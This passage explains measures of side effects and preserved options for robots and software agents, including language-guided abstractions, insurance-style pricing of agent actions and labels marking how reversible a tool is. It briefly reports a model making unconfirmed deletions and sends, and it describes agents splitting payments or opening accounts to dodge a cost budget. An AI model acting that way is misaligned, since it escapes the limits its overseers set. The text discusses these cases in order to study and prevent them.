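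The advantage of this method is that the robot only needs to ask about features that a useful plan would change. If the room contains a hundred other ornaments and every good route leaves them undisturbed, the robot doesn't need to ask about any of them. An option measure would still count them all.

However, permission to change a feature is different from permission to remove an option. If the robot glues the marbles in place, the owner can never move them again. But if the description records only positions, no feature has changed, so the robot has nothing to ask about. The designer would have to include "loose or glued" as a feature. The robot's question also has to be specific, because an owner who agrees that the vase may "change" might be thinking only of moving it to a different shelf.

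### Letting a language model choose the features

Language models can now supply much of this background knowledge. In *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (2024), Andi Peng and colleagues had a person describe a robot's task in ordinary words. A language model then selected the relevant features of the scene, the system hid the others, and the robot learned the task from a few demonstrations. In simulated tasks, the resulting representations resembled those people had designed by hand and took a fraction of the time to produce. They also made the robot less likely to rely on coincidences in the demonstrations.

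A follow-up, *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (2024), addressed preferences that the person had not stated. If someone behaves differently in two similar scenes, for example by taking a longer route in one, the language model suggests a preference that could explain the difference and uses it to build the representation. When the model is unsure, it can ask the person.

Both methods are designed to help a robot complete the current task, so they discard whatever that task doesn't need. An option measure has to keep what the next task might need. A designer could ask the language model for many likely tasks, make a small description for each, and average the fraction of states an action removes from each description. Suppose the model lists 20 tasks, of which six depend on whether the vase is intact and two on whether the marbles are in a certain place. Each of these eight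 descriptions has two states. Breaking the vase removes half the states in six of them, so the average loss over all 20 tasks is 0.15. Gluing the marbles removes half the states in two, for an average loss of 0.05. Describing the marbles in more detail changes neither average.

But a list of tasks can be lopsided, like a list of goals. Adding ten marble games to the task list lowers the average loss from breaking the vase to 0.10 and raises the average loss from gluing the marbles to 0.20, so the robot would break the vase.

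The same difficulty affects Heitzig and Potham's plan to draw the goals for their power measure from language models. The plan would need statistics about people rather than data about each individual, and they hope it would reduce the risk from wrong models of what someone wants. The list might still have the flaws that *The Grounding Gap* found: too many goals that are variations on a phrase and too few that concern feelings, such as keeping a vase because it was a gift. Comparing lists from several models might not reveal the problem, because the models resemble one another.

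### Writing down what counts

Software agents offer an easier case, because people have already divided up much of the world these agents act in. A ledger has accounts and a calendar has events because somebody designed them that way. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) uses these divisions to define side effects for insurance. A contract lists the external parts of the world that matter, such as financial ledgers, databases, messages to other people, legal commitments and security permissions; the agent's private reasoning doesn't count. An action has a side effect if, compared with doing nothing, it changes the likely future of at least one listed part, and the agent can't undo the change on its own within agreed limits of time and cost.

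The contract also fixes a safe default for each action, such as saving a draft instead of sending an email. The price of an action a is

c(a) = ρ(L after a) − ρ(L after the safe default),

where L is the eventual financial loss and ρ measures how bad a range of possible losses is. If sending an email has a 1% chance of causing a $5,000 loss and saving a draft has none, a plain average gives a price of $50. Chen's preferred version of ρ gives extra weight to large losses, so the price would be higher. The agent has a budget and may act only if a cautious estimate of the price fits within what remains.

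Chen also deals with agents that split one large action into many small ones. Suppose the price of paying out E dollars is E²/100. One payment of $100 then costs $100, while ten payments of $10 cost only $10 in total. Chen solves this by charging for the increase in the running total, which makes the price $100 either way. This works only if the contract counts all the payments together, so an agent that could open new accounts might still avoid the charge. The paper proves its results mathematically and leaves experiments to companion papers.

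A list of designated components specifies what to measure, but an option measure would still need a resolution, meaning how finely to divide each component's values. For example, a database might record whether a signed contract is on file and how bright an office display is. An agent can delete the only copy of the contract or lock the brightness permanently. Under relative reachability, deleting the contract has a loss of 1/2. Locking the brightness also has a loss of 1/2 if the database stores only "dim" and "bright", but a loss of 0.99 if it stores whole numbers from 0 to 100. With the finer scale, the agent would delete the contract because that has the smaller loss. Chen avoids this problem by pricing losses in money, which requires someone to estimate what each loss is worth.

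Another approach, used in *Can You Undo It?* as well, is to label each tool by whether its effects can be undone. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, built a simulated office with 18 tools and gave each tool one of four labels:

| Label | Example | Rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pure | Work out the date of next Friday | Don't call it if the answer is already known |
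| Read | Look up an email | Don't repeat it unless something has changed |
| Write | Move a calendar event | Check the current state first |
| Destructive | Send an email or delete an event | Get the user's confirmation |

The labels are based on an action's consequences, so sending an email counts as destructive because nobody can make the recipients forget it, even though it only adds a message to the sender's mailbox. Each tool also lists the resources it reads and changes, so a program can check an agent's record for violations without a human judge. One small model made 94 unconfirmed deletions and sends in the main test. After training, its success rate rose from 53% to 99% in familiar situations and from 74% to 83% in an unfamiliar online shop. But the habit of asking for confirmation carried over only partly to new tools. The model seemed to have linked it to the names of the tools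 it knew, and adding the labels to the descriptions of new tools helped only a little.

Such labels work well where undoing a change in the records also undoes it in the world. "Move a calendar event" counts as correctable, but if an agent moves a meeting to a time after a job offer expires, moving it back doesn't restore the offer. Someone who cares about the offer has to notice that it depends on the meeting. The room with the vase has no records to consult unless someone has written them.

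### A test for any option measure

Whatever representation a designer chooses, a simple test can show how much an option measure depends on it:

1. List the actions to compare, including at least one that does no damage.
2. Describe the situation in several ways. Split a feature into finer values, merge some of them, or leave the feature out.
3. Score every action under each description. If the agent will weigh the penalty against a task reward, use the combined score.
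4. For each pair of actions, check whether the order ever reverses.

For the room, the table below gives the losses under relative reachability for four actions. The robot can choose how the vase breaks.

| Conditions of the vase | Marble arrangements | Break the vase | Glue the marbles | Do both | Take a harmless detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0 |
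| 10 | 4 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.975 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

The four actions make six pairs, and only the order of breaking and gluing reverses. The detour is never worse than any other action, and doing both kinds of damage is never better than any other, although some of these pairs are tied in places.

In all the stable pairs, the robot can reach every outcome after taking the detour that it can reach after breaking the vase. The detour therefore leaves at least as many macrostates within reach, however someone divides up the outcomes. A measure that counts reachable macrostates can therefore never score breaking the vase higher, but the robot might still choose to break it if the detour requires much more effort. This is why the third step uses the combined score.

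Breaking the vase and gluing the marbles each preserve outcomes that the other rules out. Breaking rules out an intact vase, and gluing rules out rearranging the marbles. A designer can make the measure favour either action by splitting the outcomes that only that action preserves into enough parts, provided the robot can choose among them. For every pair like this, some description therefore reverses the ranking, even if a designer who tries five descriptions doesn't find one. The designer can reasonably ignore a reversal that appears only under strange descriptions, such as one that distinguishes a thousand patterns of shards. But if two descriptions that both seem natural disagree, the measure hasn't settled which action to favour.

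In a large environment, nobody can list every outcome, but the same test works with estimates. A designer could vary the number of outputs from an encoder like the one used in SafeLife, or have a language model generate 10, 100 and 1,000 goals. Learned estimates vary by chance, so the designer should run each setting several times and check that a reversal is larger than the variation between runs.

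When a reversal appears, we can ask a person about it, and the question is often much narrower than asking what they value in general. In the room, we would ask the owner whether they would rather lose the vase or the ability to move the marbles.
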